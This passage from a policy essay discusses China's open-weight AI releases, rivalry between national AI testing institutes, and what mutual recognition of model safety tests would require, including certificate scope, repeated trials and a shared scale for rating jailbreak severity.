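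Releasing open weights is also a way to win customers. The economist Alicia García Herrero, another contributor to the CEIAS collection, argues that China wants open models to become the global default, which would erode American companies' prices and market share. But she says that companies cannot charge much for weights they give away, and that Chinese developers are already competing away their profits. Chatham House reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded nearly a billion times, but downloads by themselves do not bring in money to develop the next model.

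Poorer countries still benefit when developers release models for commercial reasons, but a commercial motive makes future releases less certain. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights. Forum participants told Tanner and colleagues that commercial pressure is also moving Chinese developers toward staged releases. American policy, by contrast, could shift toward open release. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for lower barriers to open models in the United States, and Nvidia has published an open model.

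The case for access to a model with K3's abilities looks stronger if determined attackers already have comparable tools. That judgment may not hold for the next model, and nobody can reverse a mistaken release. Developers should therefore have to show what a model can do without safeguards before they publish its weights. This proposal has some diplomatic basis. In July 2026 a forum of the Asia-Pacific group APEC, whose members include the United States and China, encouraged support for open models with strong safeguards in APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). The statement did not define strong safeguards or require anyone to adopt them.

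WAICO could go further without any power over developers. When it matches buyers with suppliers, it could list only models that had passed an agreed test before publication, which would give Chinese companies a commercial reason to comply. It is unclear whether China would let other members write the test.

### Whether rival testers lower standards or catch each other's mistakes

Developers have a reason to seek a lenient tester only if a good result brings them a benefit, such as permission to sell, and few results currently do. The United States has made releases depend on its own approval, and no government has shown signs of accepting a test by WAICO or CAICT in place of its own rules. Forum shopping would become a real danger if WAICO's members began buying only CAICT-approved models, or if several governments accepted reports from any recognized tester.

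Testers that rely on voluntary access are especially exposed to pressure. A company that dislikes a harsh report can withhold its next model, and a center without legal standing can do little about that. Governments can apply pressure too. CAISI's staff now report to the White House, which also wants American AI to sell abroad, and CAICT is a state institute in a country that promotes its own models.

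The same rivalry can motivate each side to look for flaws in the other's models. American officials had an incentive to find weaknesses in K3, and they published one within a week of its launch. But they also had an incentive to make K3 look inferior. CAISI (2026) has said that it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, so a reader might want a second opinion on its ranking. The British institute's participation makes the ranking more credible, as does the use of a public test built at Carnegie Mellon University, which Chinese researchers can run on K3 themselves.

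Western institutes can verify claims about China's open models much better than Chinese testers can verify claims about America's closed ones. Chinese testers cannot download the closed models, and there is no sign that they get the versions without safeguards that American companies give CAISI. If China stopped publishing weights, Western institutes would lose most of their advantage.

### What mutual recognition of tests would require

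Mutual recognition means governments accept one another's test results instead of repeating every test. The OECD has had such a system for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory follows the common methods and quality rules, other participating countries must accept its safety data, and inspectors check that each country monitors its laboratories properly. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. This arrangement would suit AI, since the United States, the EU and China are unlikely to let anyone else decide what they permit.

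Testers would first have to agree on what they had tested. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model but behave differently because their safeguards differ, so a result for one could mislead a government about the other. A certificate would need to identify the version, the safeguards, the tools available to the model and the computing budget. It should lapse when the developer changes any of these. Several forum participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues favored continuous assessment for similar reasons.

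Testers would also need to run each test enough times. K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, another honest tester making ten attempts would have a 35% chance of seeing no successes (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Two governments would then receive opposite findings about whether the model can complete the attack. A tester would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

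Sharing test questions is another difficulty, because models can learn tests that circulate widely. Scale AI, an American company, kept its 600 chemistry questions private when it built a test with CAISSI, according to FedScoop. Two testers who do not trust each other will not want to exchange such questions. They could instead run their separate tests on the same open-weight models and see whether the rankings agree. Agreement would suggest that each could rely on the other's results for models that only one of them can examine.

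A shared scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is would also help. The dispute over Fable was partly about whether the Amazon finding justified a worldwide withdrawal, and there was no common standard for judging that. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Companies have an interest in a scale that makes their own failures look minor, so governments should test it on past cases before adopting it.

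Recognition would also need a duty to pass on news of incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary company reports have proved insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting with powers to investigate. Between rival countries, the duty could start with open-weight models, for which a warning is the main remedy left. Participants in the July forum mentioned responses to such incidents as one of the few subjects on which the UN General Assembly might achieve something if the United States and China cooperated.

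The network's guidance gives its ten members a basis for recognizing one another's automated tests. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes the guidance as help for outside evaluators, which is far short of a duty to accept their results. China could take part in comparisons on published models without joining the network, perhaps through CAICT's offer to pool resources. Results from the NSA's classified tests would have to be left out of any such system, because no foreign government could check them.
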